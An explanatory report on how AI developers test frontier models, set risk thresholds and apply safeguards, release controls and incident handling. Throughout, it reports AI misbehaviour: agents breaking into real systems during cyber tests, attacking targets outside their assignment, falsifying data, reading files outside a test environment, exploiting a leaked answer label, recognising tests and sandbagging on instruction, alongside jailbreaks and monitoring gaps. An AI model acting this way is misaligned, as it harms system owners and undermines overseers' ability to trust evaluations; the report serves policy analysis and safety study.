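### Why one round of testing gives only a lower bound

A model's score depends on its instructions, its tools and how long it can work. Elicitation is testers' effort to draw out the model's full ability. OpenAI tries to match what the attacker in its threat model could achieve. It uses the most powerful settings, the best available scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks), and a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds. If it plans to release the weights, it should also fine-tune the model, since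 attackers could do the same. Seven of the twelve policies METR compared include a commitment to elicitation.

How refusals are scored can determine whether a model crosses the threshold. Astra's raw score on the 60-question test is 63.33%, which is below the threshold. Counting every refusal as correct adds 16 questions and raises the score to 90%, which is above it. This adjusted score is an upper limit, because the model would probably have got some of those questions wrong. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, leaves refused questions out of its calculations. By that method, Astra would have answered about 38 of 44 questions correctly, or 86%, which is still above the threshold.

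Testing a version without refusals avoids this guesswork, but it doesn't always produce a higher score. On the protein task, a version of Astra trained to be helpful without safety limits scored 0.35, lower than the ordinary model's 0.40. OpenAI used the higher figure.

Testers can establish only that a model can do at least as much as they saw, however thorough they are. If they try three methods and the best one scores 50, an attacker with more time might find a fourth that scores 65 with the same model. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound. For the same reason, a finding that a model is below a threshold can go out of date as tools improve.

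How long a test runs can matter as much as its method. OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a well-defended web browser without their guidance and recorded the first success after 29 hours. If they had stopped after a day, they would have recorded a failure.

### When a developer cannot rule a danger out

Many test results will be unclear, because a low score may understate a model's ability and a high score may overstate the danger. OpenAI reports that it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. It gives this as an example of caution and does not promise to do so every time. Other companies have done much the same. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully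 help novices develop biological weapons.

OpenAI applied the rule to Astra's hacking ability on the basis of a few days of results. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical tier and was pausing internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. By 1 September, it had enough evidence to say that Astra met the threshold.

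The rule is valuable because it puts the burden of proof on the developer. A company with poor tests could otherwise carry on as normal because it had found no proof of danger. The rule gives that company more duties, and so a reason to improve its tests.

No test can exclude a danger completely, though, so the developer must decide how unlikely is unlikely enough. Let p be the probability that the model is over the threshold, M the cost of missing a real danger, and F the cost of a false alarm. If precautions would prevent the harm, they are worth taking when:

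p × M > (1 − p) × F, so p > F / (F + M).

If missing a danger is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act when the probability of danger is above 1%, but if it is only nine times as bad, the threshold rises to 10%.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives a figure for this. In September 2026, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Claude Mythos 5.1 fell short of its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. It released Claude Fable 5.1, the version for general use, with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor. Readers cannot tell whether this uncertainty was 1% or 30%, and the difference could decide the tier under a strict "cannot rule out" rule.

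A false alarm costs time, computing power and lawful uses of the model. Astra was not a false alarm, but its safeguards show how large these costs can be:

- On 18 August, a significant number of OpenAI's research jobs were still on hold while staff moved them to more secure systems.
- OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the cost of running the models it monitored.
- OpenAI warned customers that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including some with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.
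- Without special access, Astra completed 2.4% of a set of tasks in which security staff show that a flaw is exploitable. With special access it completed 92%.

The rule caused some of these burdens, but OpenAI was also responding to an incident in which its agents, while taking a cybersecurity test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident also contributed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models.

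Most of the losses from a false alarm fall on the developer and its customers, while the public suffers most of the harm from a missed danger. A company that considers only its own losses will therefore set F too high relative to M and act too late.

### Working out a safety margin

A safety margin is the distance between the test result that triggers action and the level the developer thinks is dangerous. It allows for progress between tests and for abilities the testers failed to draw out.

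In an invented example, a model becomes dangerous at a score of 80. Scores rise by 5 points a month, the developer tests every six months, and better elicitation could add 10 points. The alarm must then be at:

80 − (5 × 6) − 10 = 40.

A model that scores 39 today could reach 69 by the next test, or 79 with better elicitation, just under the dangerous level of 80. A model that scores 50 could reach 80 in four months, two months before its next test.

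If the developer tests every two months, the alarm can be set at 80 − (5 × 2) − 10 = 60. A model that gains 5 points a month takes four months to go from 40 to 60, so testing more often lets the developer put off the stricter duties by four months. The table shows how the alarm changes with other assumptions.

| Months between tests | Rise per month | Possible gain from elicitation | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
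| 6 | 5 | 10 | 40 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 60 |
| 6 | 5 | 20 | 30 |
| 6 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 50 |

The developer may also need time to respond. If building safeguards takes two months, the alarm in the first row must be set another 10 points lower, at 30.

The weakest assumption is that scores rise steadily. On a test of breaking through software like that in OpenAI's own systems, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 1 of 22 targets and Astra succeeded on 10. That 41-percentage-point jump is larger than the 40-point margin in the example. A developer can reduce this problem by testing checkpoints during training as well as at fixed intervals.

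OpenAI says it includes "appropriate safety margins" in its decisions, but it doesn't state their size. It would struggle to do so for the biological tests, because nobody has measured the score at which a model becomes dangerous. A good expert's performance is a convenient reference point, but the danger could begin above or below it.

### How tests go wrong

A test is saturated when models do so well on it that it no longer distinguishes more dangerous models from less dangerous ones. The usual sign is a near-maximum score with little effort. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tried. OpenAI has retired two older hacking tests because of saturation and may retire two of the four biological tests in the table above.

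A saturated test cannot rule out that a model has reached a tier, so companies have to decide how to interpret a high score. A version of Claude Mythos 5.1 without safeguards ran simulated influence campaigns well enough to score in the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result "inconclusive" because the test appeared saturated and its targets were simulated people. These are good reasons to doubt that the model had reached the tier, but they don't rule it out.

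High scores can also come from memory. In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled and used a different published flaw. In response, OpenAI built a test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended.

Other faults in a test can be found only by reading the model's work. In a test of protein binding, OpenAI gave models five candidates without telling them that exactly one was correct. Some unfinished versions of Astra learned this from a label that the testers had left in the test environment. The finished model scored 0.0%, compared with 7.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests that the test may also have been a poor measure of real ability. OpenAI has retired the test.

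Signs of weak elicitation include many refusals and a score that jumps when testers change the settings. Weak elicitation is harder to notice when testers have tried only one approach, because they have no other results to compare.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that can detect that it is being tested may behave better than in real use. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that this ability had become more common, and warned that dangerous capabilities could go undetected as a result. Testers look for signs of it mainly in the model's written reasoning. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that 41.1% of Astra's samples at one high reasoning setting mentioned being in a test, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At Astra's maximum setting, the figure was 50.6%.

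In one Apollo test, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo nevertheless concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because the model often recognised tests and Apollo had little time for testing.

OpenAI tried to check how much recognising a test affected behaviour by replaying 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, 53% fewer than the 73 GPT-5.6 Sol received. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags. This is fairly good evidence that recognition does not explain the whole improvement, but the check misses any case in which a model recognised the test without saying so. In June 2026 Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely separate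 tests from real use, though it had so far seen only modest effects on behaviour.

For capability tests, the greater worry is sandbagging, where a model does worse on purpose. A low score is then poor evidence of the model's ability, and the developer loses its main way of ruling out a danger. OpenAI's framework requires it to either find an elicitation method that overcomes sandbagging or use a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability. Anthropic's monitoring found no sandbagging by Claude Mythos 5.1. OpenAI found that Astra could sandbag without detection when testers told it to, but this does not show that it would do so unprompted.

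### Company, outside and government testers

Companies do most of the testing themselves. Anthropic says it ran most of its evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house. Testing in-house lets a company remove a model's safeguards, spend heavily on elicitation and use confidential material. One of OpenAI's tests, for instance, consists of 41 real bugs from its own research, and Astra solved 78% of them. The disadvantage is that the company chooses the tests, sets the thresholds and loses money if the result is bad.

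Outside evaluators have less reason than developers do to hope for a good result, and they often know more about a particular danger. SecureBio tested Astra with and without safeguards. Astra scored 57.8% on a virology test, which was the highest score SecureBio had recorded and close to OpenAI's own result on a set of SecureBio's questions. METR's findings on automated research were consistent with Anthropic's view that the risk from Mythos 5.1 was low.

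Independent testing can also produce less alarming results than a developer's own. Irregular, a security laboratory, gave Astra 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own experts, using a different set-up, saw Astra break into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. If OpenAI had relied on Irregular's result alone, it might have placed Astra in a lower tier.

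External evaluators often have little time. Apollo had three days with Astra and could see the model's reasoning on only two of them. It also had no access to the reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to use an older model for comparison. Time pressure usually shows in a list of unfinished tests or in conclusions that the evaluators themselves call weak. Both examples come from a single launch, so they don't show how common the problem is.

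Giving a model to outsiders also creates a security risk. During external testing of Claude Mythos 5.1, a partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files outside that environment. Anthropic rated the incident low severity. For Astra, OpenAI said it would recommend security controls to outside partners who run the riskier tests.

Government institutes can design tests around public concerns that a company might not choose to examine. The UK AI Security Institute built such a test for Astra after recent cases in which models had attacked real open-source software projects. It gave Astra difficult cybersecurity tasks in a simulation and checked whether the model attacked targets outside its assignment. Astra did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. OpenAI had recorded no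 such attempts in its own related test, where the forbidden target was a planted system.

The institute's result also has a weakness, because Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute could not yet say how much this affected Astra's actions. The institute was also short of time and did not complete its tests of how well monitors could follow Astra on longer tasks.

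Governments have one further advantage in testing for nuclear risks, because they can give their own testers the classified information that companies lack.

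## What the tiers require before a model is released

Some of a tier's requirements take effect during training, but most take effect only when the developer wants to release the model.

### Duties at each stage

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI can keep training a model in the High tier if its security is good enough, and most other restrictions apply only at release. The table shows the High tier's requirements for biological and hacking abilities. For AI self-improvement, the tier requires only security controls.

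| Stage | Main danger | What OpenAI requires of a High model |
|---|---|---|
| Continued training | Someone steals the model | Security controls that meet the High standard |
| Internal deployment | Staff misuse the model, or it acts against the company's intentions | For hacking ability, safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use |
| Limited access | An approved user turns out to be an attacker | Safeguards against misuse, which can include vetting |
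| General release | Anyone can try to misuse the model | Safeguards against misuse by people nobody has vetted |
| Downloadable weights | Users remove the safeguards, and OpenAI cannot recall the model | A new assessment if the existing one no longer applies |

The Critical tier also requires OpenAI to halt development, even if it never plans to release the model. OpenAI reasons that its approach at this level must withstand attackers inside and outside the company, as well as the model itself. OpenAI itself decides which safeguards are enough to end the halt, and it had not yet specified them when it published the framework in April 2025.

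A developer may also discover that a model has crossed a threshold before the safeguards are ready. Under the May 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic would then promptly use interim measures to reduce the risk to an acceptable level until the full ASL-3 safeguards were in place. This avoids an automatic halt, but Anthropic itself decides whether the interim measures are adequate.

Releasing the weights is the hardest stage to make safe. People who download a model run it on their own computers, where the developer cannot read their requests, block an answer or close an account. They can also train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. The main remaining protection is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, for instance by filtering its training data, which OpenAI lists as a possible safeguard. A company that relies on monitoring users to justify releasing a High model therefore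 needs a different justification before it can publish the weights.

### Refusals, classifiers and vetted access

Refusal training teaches a model to turn down harmful requests. It works well against people who ask directly, but a jailbreak can get around it. OpenAI proposes to test refusals by having experts attack the model and recording how often they succeed with a given level of resources. It would also pay members of the public for jailbreaks they find.

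Misuse classifiers are separate AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers. An attacker who gets the main model to help must also get past the classifier. In October 2024 Anthropic described plans for a classifier that updates its score as the model writes, so that it can act before the answer is complete. Slower checks would follow, in which a model that takes little compute to run would scan conversations and pass suspicious ones to a stronger model. Anthropic also planned a procedure for fixing new jailbreaks quickly, which matters mostly after release.

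Vetted access limits a dangerous ability to approved people who have a good reason to use it. Anthropic planned to judge applicants on their trustworthiness and the benefits of their intended use. Identity checks also make it harder for a banned user to open another account. Vetting doesn't help if an approved user lies or has their password stolen.

These three safeguards mainly guard against human attackers. For a misaligned model, OpenAI would accept other arguments, such as that the model cannot carry out long tasks alone, that monitors would catch it in time, or that it has no access to the tools it would need. One proposed test is to train an agent to be hostile and see whether the monitors detect it. Another is to test the model against simpler versions of the company's own security controls. If it cannot get past those, the real controls are more likely to work.

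### Securing the weights

A thief who copies the weights can remove every safeguard described above, just as someone who downloads them legally can. This is why OpenAI's security requirements for a High model begin during training.

OpenAI's High standard is a list of practices. Staff get only the access their job requires and log in with more than one form of identification. More than one person must approve changes to critical infrastructure, a team watches for intrusions around the clock, and outside auditors check the controls regularly. The list is sensible, but it does not specify which attackers the controls should be able to stop.

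In 2024, Anthropic planned more specific controls for ASL-3. Nobody would have permanent, high-level access to the weights. An employee who needed access would have to give a reason, use a hardware security key and get a colleague's approval, and the access would expire. Anthropic also planned to put fake weights in its systems as bait, since anyone who accessed them would probably be an intruder.

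A policy can instead define a security level by the attacker it has to stop. RAND, an American research institute, defines five such levels for protecting model weights. The fourth, SL4, should stop the ordinary operations of the most capable state hacking groups, but not their highest-priority ones. Anthropic recommends security roughly at SL4 for any developer whose models can replace the scarce experts needed to make new biological weapons, or can automate AI research. For models that can automate AI research, it also recommends controls that would stop even a company's chief executive from getting around the rules on internal use.

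Anthropic's plans for itself are more modest than its recommendations for the industry. If a model crosses the threshold for new biological weapons, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to a wider range of uses. For automated research, it promises to explore unconventional ways of achieving much better security, to keep central logs of all critical development work, and to use AI to search those logs for threats. It does not promise SL4 in either case. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot commit to the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally, so its policy allows it to have a model for which it recommends SL4 security without having that security in place.

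### One model with two sets of safeguards

In June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. One of these, Claude Fable 5, was for everyone. Its classifiers checked for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one. When a classifier flagged a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and Anthropic told the user. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

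Claude Mythos 5 was the same model without the cybersecurity safeguards, meant for a small group of security teams and infrastructure providers. Anthropic also planned a programme for biology researchers that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones.

Fable and Mythos can do the same things in principle, so capability tests would put them in the same tier. They differ in who can use the dangerous abilities, and therefore in residual risk. A policy based only on capability would have to treat them alike, either keeping Fable from the public or releasing Mythos to everyone.

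Anthropic published a good deal of evidence for Fable's safeguards:

- With the classifiers on, Fable made no progress on a set of hacking tasks, although the testers did not try to evade the safeguards.
- An outside partner sent single harmful requests about cyberattacks, both plainly and with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable complied with none of them.
- Outside hackers looking for a reward found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours.
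- The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short initial test.

The last result deserves the most weight, because the institute had little time and a determined attacker may have a lot. A thousand hours is also very little compared with the time users spend on a popular model. Anthropic accepted that it probably could not prevent every universal jailbreak. It aimed to make the remaining ones take enough time and resources to develop that it could catch them before anyone used them widely.

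Anthropic later suspended access to both models. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that they returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked, in over 99% of cases, the jailbreak technique that had led to US export controls. Pre-launch tests had evidently not dealt with that technique.

Strict safeguards also block legitimate work. At launch, Fable passed most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model. In August, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic had cut the number of biology blocks by about 85%, while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology. If nearly all the requests that are no longer blocked are harmless, the risk may have hardly changed despite the large drop in blocks.

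Anthropic has kept the arrangement for later models. Its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two verification programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences, through which organisations could apply for access to Mythos.

### How much the safeguards must stop

In the invented example of 20 attacks a year and a tolerance of 0.001 additional successes, suppose a new model without safeguards raises each attempt's chance of success by 0.005. It would add 20 × 0.005 = 0.1 successful attacks a year, 100 times the tolerance, so safeguards must stop at least 99% of the increase. If they stop 90%, the model still adds 0.01 a year, ten times the tolerance.

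Two weaker safeguards can sometimes stop 99% of attackers together. If refusal training stops 90% of attackers and a classifier stops 90% of the rest, 1% get through. But people who can get past the first safeguard are likely to be more skilled than average. If the classifier stops only half of them, 5% get through and the model adds 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 successes, five times the tolerance. A developer should therefore test its safeguards together, against the same attackers, rather than multiply their separate results.

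Attackers can try again, so a classifier that blocks 99% of attempts may stop fewer than 99% of attackers. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of working, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. The developer has to notice and ban that person early. The figure Poireault reported for Fable also covers only one technique, and attackers can look for others.

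When a developer offers the same model in two forms, the risk from both counts toward the same tolerance. Suppose the public version's safeguards stop 99% of the increase, leaving an increase of 0.001. If vetting for the unrestricted version also lets in one attacker in a hundred, 0.2 of the 20 attempts each year get the model's full help, which adds another 0.2 × 0.005 = 0.001. Each version meets the tolerance by itself, but together they add about twice as much risk as it allows.

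### Arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer states an overall claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. In the invented example, the overall claim is that the model will add no more than 0.001 successful attacks a year. It depends on four smaller claims: that people make about 20 attempts a year, that the model raises each attempt's chance of success by no more than 0.005, that safeguards stop 99% of that increase, and that attackers cannot access a version of the model without those safeguards. If any of these is badly wrong, the overall claim may be wrong too.

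OpenAI makes this argument in a Safeguards Report. For each way OpenAI thinks a release could lead to severe harm, the report sets out the relevant safeguards, the evidence that they work and the risk that remains. For each plausible route to misuse that OpenAI knows of, it must be able to show that attackers cannot get the model's help, that OpenAI would catch them before they did too much damage, or that the people with access will not misuse the model. The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend release, ask for more tests, or recommend stronger safeguards or narrower access.

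Before 2025, OpenAI judged safeguards by repeating its capability tests on the model with the safeguards in place. It now rightly calls that approach "flawed". A protected model may score badly because it refuses direct requests, but those refusals are no evidence of how it would respond to a good jailbreak.

The eight claims about misaligned models in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report form a more elaborate safety case. The third claim is that Anthropic's models are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects all their behaviour. Anthropic gives four grounds: its experience with earlier models, its experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, the way it trained these models, and its tests of their alignment. It thinks that two of these make hidden misalignment "unlikely" and the other two only "somewhat unlikely". Together they can support "very unlikely"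 only if they are reasonably independent. A model that behaved well whenever it recognised a test could undermine more than one of them at once, and Anthropic lists this kind of awareness among the limitations of its argument.

The developer also has to be very sure that its safeguards will not fail altogether. Suppose they stop 99.5% of the increase when they work, so the model adds 0.0005 successes a year, half the tolerance. Let q be the probability that they fail completely, in which case the model adds 0.1. The expected number is within the tolerance when:

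(1 − q) × 0.0005 + q × 0.1 ≤ 0.001, so q ≤ 0.005.

Even if its safeguards are twice as good as necessary, the developer can accept only about a one in 200 chance that they fail completely. Few tests of a new safeguard could justify that much confidence, so to stay within its risk tolerance, the developer needs a wide safety margin or a way to withdraw the model quickly.

A safety case is more useful if the developer states in advance what would prove it wrong. OpenAI promises in its Frontier Governance Framework to record why it considers a model's risks acceptable, along with the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might no longer hold. Those conditions should include a universal jailbreak, stolen weights, new tools that make the model much more helpful to attackers, and the discovery of a route into the model that the safeguards do not cover.

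Anthropic discovered such a route in 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company's biological classifiers did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms contractors used to give feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the logs used to flag dangerous conversations for review. Anthropic acknowledged that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of its contracting firms.

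Anthropic then used a model to search the conversations, which flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and a sample of 30 from the tests and found no clearly concerning misuse. The Next Web reported that Anthropic thought the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, but also thought it more likely that similar gaps existed elsewhere.

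In the invented example, if 5% of attackers could use an unprotected route like this and safeguards stopped 99% of the others, the model would add 0.1 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 0.006 successes a year, about six times the tolerance. Anthropic's safety case had failed whether or not anyone exploited the gap, because the company had not considered the feedback platforms when it assessed its models in February. It was right to revise its rating from that assessment from very low to low.

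Nobody had turned the classifiers on for those users, so the classifiers themselves had not failed. Ordinary mistakes like this may be at least as dangerous as clever jailbreaks. In an earlier risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had admitted to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It considered such errors tolerable for that model but not for more capable ones.

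### How far the policies restrict training

Critics often object that these policies mostly control release and leave developers almost free to train what they like. The policies partly support this objection. OpenAI must secure a model rated High while training it, but can keep making it more capable. In some cases, its Frontier Governance Framework also covers models that OpenAI uses only internally, to address risks that arise when a model gets around oversight.

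Anthropic's policy used to be stricter on this point. GovAI notes that in the first version, the company committed to pause both development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic now commits to delaying development only if it has, or is about to have, a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Even then, the commitment ends if Anthropic believes it no longer has a significant lead. Anthropic has clarified that it can still pause at any time, but it does not commit to doing so outside these conditions.

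Developers can reply that a model does little harm until someone uses it. If it sits on a secure server, the main danger is theft, and the policies already require security during training. This argument is convincing for a model that isn't connected to anything, but less so for modern reinforcement learning, in which a model may run code and use tools as it learns.

It also does not cover a finished model that the company uses internally. The Next Web reported that Claude writes a large majority of the code that Anthropic adds to its main software. Anthropic also had an unreleased model, Model 2, that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and had not gone through the company's full set of pre-release tests. Anthropic does review models before using them internally, and it discussed Model 2 in its Risk Report. But a model with access to a developer's own code could do serious damage even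 if no outside customer ever used it.

A developer can write a limit on training, though this is hard because nobody knows what a model can do until they have trained it. The Critical tier's extra safeguards apply to models that OpenAI forecasts will reach that tier, as well as to those that have. A developer can also test checkpoints and slow down when the results are worrying, as OpenAI did with Astra in August 2026.

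Anthropic cites competition as its reason for loosening its commitment. It argues that if one careful developer stops training, the least careful ones will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. That may be a good reason for a company not to stop alone, but it doesn't show that training is safe. The same argument could also justify releasing a model without adequate safeguards, unless the company says where it would stop regardless of its rivals.

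Rules on release restrain training indirectly, because a company has less reason to spend money on a model it cannot sell. But this restraint weakens as models become useful for AI research, since a company can then benefit from a model it never releases.

The objection is therefore stronger against the rules on internal use than against those on training itself. A policy could answer much of it by requiring a full assessment before staff first give a new model access to important systems. OpenAI's requirement to guard against misalignment before large-scale internal use partly addresses the objection, but it applies only to models with High hacking ability, and OpenAI does not define "large-scale". A framework document by METR (2025), which draws partly on California's law, takes a broader approach. It uses a single decision process for development, release and use. At each point, the developer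 compares the assessed risk with its tiers and checks whether its safeguards are strong enough.

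## What the tiers require after release

When a developer approves a release, it assesses the model as people can use it at that time. The risk can rise later even if the developer doesn't change the model, because outsiders may build better tools around it, someone may publish a jailbreak, or more people may start using it. Further training by the developer can also raise the risk.

In the hypothetical example of 20 attacks a year, a model whose safeguards stop 99% of attackers barely meets the tolerance of 0.001 added successes. The table shows how quickly later changes accumulate.

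| Situation | Attempts a year | Rise per attempt | Attackers who get through | Added successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 20 | 0.005 | 1% | 0.001 |
| Twice as many attackers use the model | 40 | 0.005 | 1% | 0.002 |
| Better tools double the help it gives | 20 | 0.01 | 1% | 0.002 |
| A new jailbreak spreads | 20 | 0.005 | 10% | 0.01 |
| All three | 40 | 0.01 | 10% | 0.04 |

In the last row the risk is 40 times the tolerance, although the approval was correct when the developer gave it.

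### Watching for misuse

OpenAI monitors released models with classifiers, other automated detection, human review and investigations. It also looks at activity outside its own services, since an attacker may plan on one platform and act on another.

Monitoring does catch people misusing AI models. In September 2026, Anthropic (2026) described misuse by suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals and spyware vendors, including a network of fake dating apps built to defraud users. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) reported that the company had also blocked research that could have led to biological weapons. According to Zimmermann's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models misused to develop biological weapons* (2026), Anthropic said that no company had yet published evidence of such misuse. Cases like these help estimate how many people attempt misuse, which is one of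 the weakest inputs to a risk estimate, but they give only a minimum because nobody can count the attempts that monitors miss.

A developer also has to keep looking for new ways around its safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company built an automated system for finding jailbreaks and compared it with the bug bounties it ran on its biological classifiers between April and September. The company concluded that the system had met its goal of at least matching the bounty hunters. That goal may still be too low. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August assessment, Mowshowitz judged that the UK AI Security Institute had been much better at finding jailbreaks than Anthropic's own methods.

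Monitoring also depends on records. When Anthropic discovered the gap in its biological classifiers, it could search its contractors' conversations only because it still had the transcripts. A company that deletes conversations quickly to protect users' privacy could not search them later, so a policy should state how long the company keeps them.

### Handling an incident

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework describes what happens when something goes wrong:

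1. OpenAI learns of a possible incident from its monitors, staff, users, regulators or the press, or by reviewing activity on or off its services.
2. It decides whether the event counts as an AI safety incident, how severe it is and which teams to notify.
3. Response teams establish the cause, scope and impact, and contain the incident if necessary.
4. OpenAI works on the underlying causes and may hold a retrospective.
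5. It checks whether a law or a voluntary commitment calls for a report to anyone outside.

These are sensible steps, but the framework has no severity scale and sets no deadlines beyond those in the law. An outsider therefore can't check whether OpenAI took an incident seriously enough or dealt with it in time.

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it online. Anthropic found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and Mowshowitz notes that events at OpenAI had prompted the search.

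That search missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found it in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR, according to the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic had published its February assessment, which rated the risk from misalignment as very low, before anyone noticed the incident. After finding the incident, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Claude found no further incidents of similar or worse severity.

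On 4 August an outside body, the UK AI Security Institute, reported another case, in which Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's testing. This time the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

All five incidents happened in tests with the cybersecurity safeguards off, so they are weak evidence of how often a released model misbehaves. They are better evidence of how well Anthropic detects such incidents, because it missed the four in its partner's tests until it went looking for them, and found one of those only by accident. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that the incidents reflected a failure of operational security as well as problems with the models' alignment. It extended its monitoring to most internal use of its frontier agents and asked every organisation that tests its unreleased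 models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to commit to safer practices.

### Reassessing every model on a schedule

Incidents and new jailbreaks prompt a reassessment only if someone notices them. Scheduled reassessments can pick up slower changes, and Anthropic's Risk Reports are the most developed example. Every three to six months, Anthropic must reassess all its released models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier Risk Reports. For each threat, it gives its evidence, describes its safeguards, estimates the remaining risk and says whether it thinks a threshold has been crossed. It must then explain whether the benefits justify the risks.

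Anthropic must also compare what it did with what it had said it would do. If its safeguards changed or lapsed since the last Risk Report, it must disclose any noteworthy cases and discuss how they affected the risk. This requirement is valuable because a company could otherwise describe its current safeguards accurately and leave out the months when they were not working.

Anthropic published its August 2026 Risk Report on 14 August, but the assessment covered models as of 15 July. If the next report takes the full six months, the information in this one will be seven months old by then. Anthropic has relaxed its timetable before. In 2024 it finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, said the extra time had improved them, and extended the interval to six months. The longer interval mattered more than the delay, because it doubled the time in which models could change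 between assessments.

### What Anthropic concluded in August 2026

Anthropic rated all its main risks as low, but was less sure of this than in February. Before the cybersecurity incidents came to light, it had rated the risk from misalignment as very low. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), a trial run for these assessments, had also rated that risk as very low.

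On automated research, Anthropic argued that its models could not yet replace its researchers. Part of its evidence came from CoBench, which tests whether a model can find the root cause of technical problems the company has already solved. By Mowshowitz's account, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and the unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8%, while Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. Anthropic left out tasks that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, could do reliably, so the scores understate how many such problems the models can diagnose. But diagnosing problems is only part of a researcher's job. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic admitted to being less confident than before because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

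Anthropic's public version of the argument was also more confident than its private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described AI as speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling, so the public wording hid how close these estimates were to it.

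For new biological weapons, Anthropic did something companies rarely do and put numbers on the danger. Mowshowitz gives its estimates as follows:

- Each well-resourced group has a 1–10% chance of trying to make a weapon much worse than COVID-19.
- Each attempt has a 1–10% chance of success.
- A finished weapon has a 5–20% chance of use per decade, whether deliberate or accidental.

For a single group, the high end is 0.10 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.002, or 1 in 500 per decade, and the low end is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.05, or 1 in 200,000. Mowshowitz reports an overall range of 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50, which is ten times higher at both ends and would fit about ten such groups. Mowshowitz thinks the estimated chance of use is far too low, given the history of such weapons. Because the estimates are published, readers can calculate that a 50% chance of use, instead of 20%, would raise the high end from 1 in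 50 to 1 in 20.

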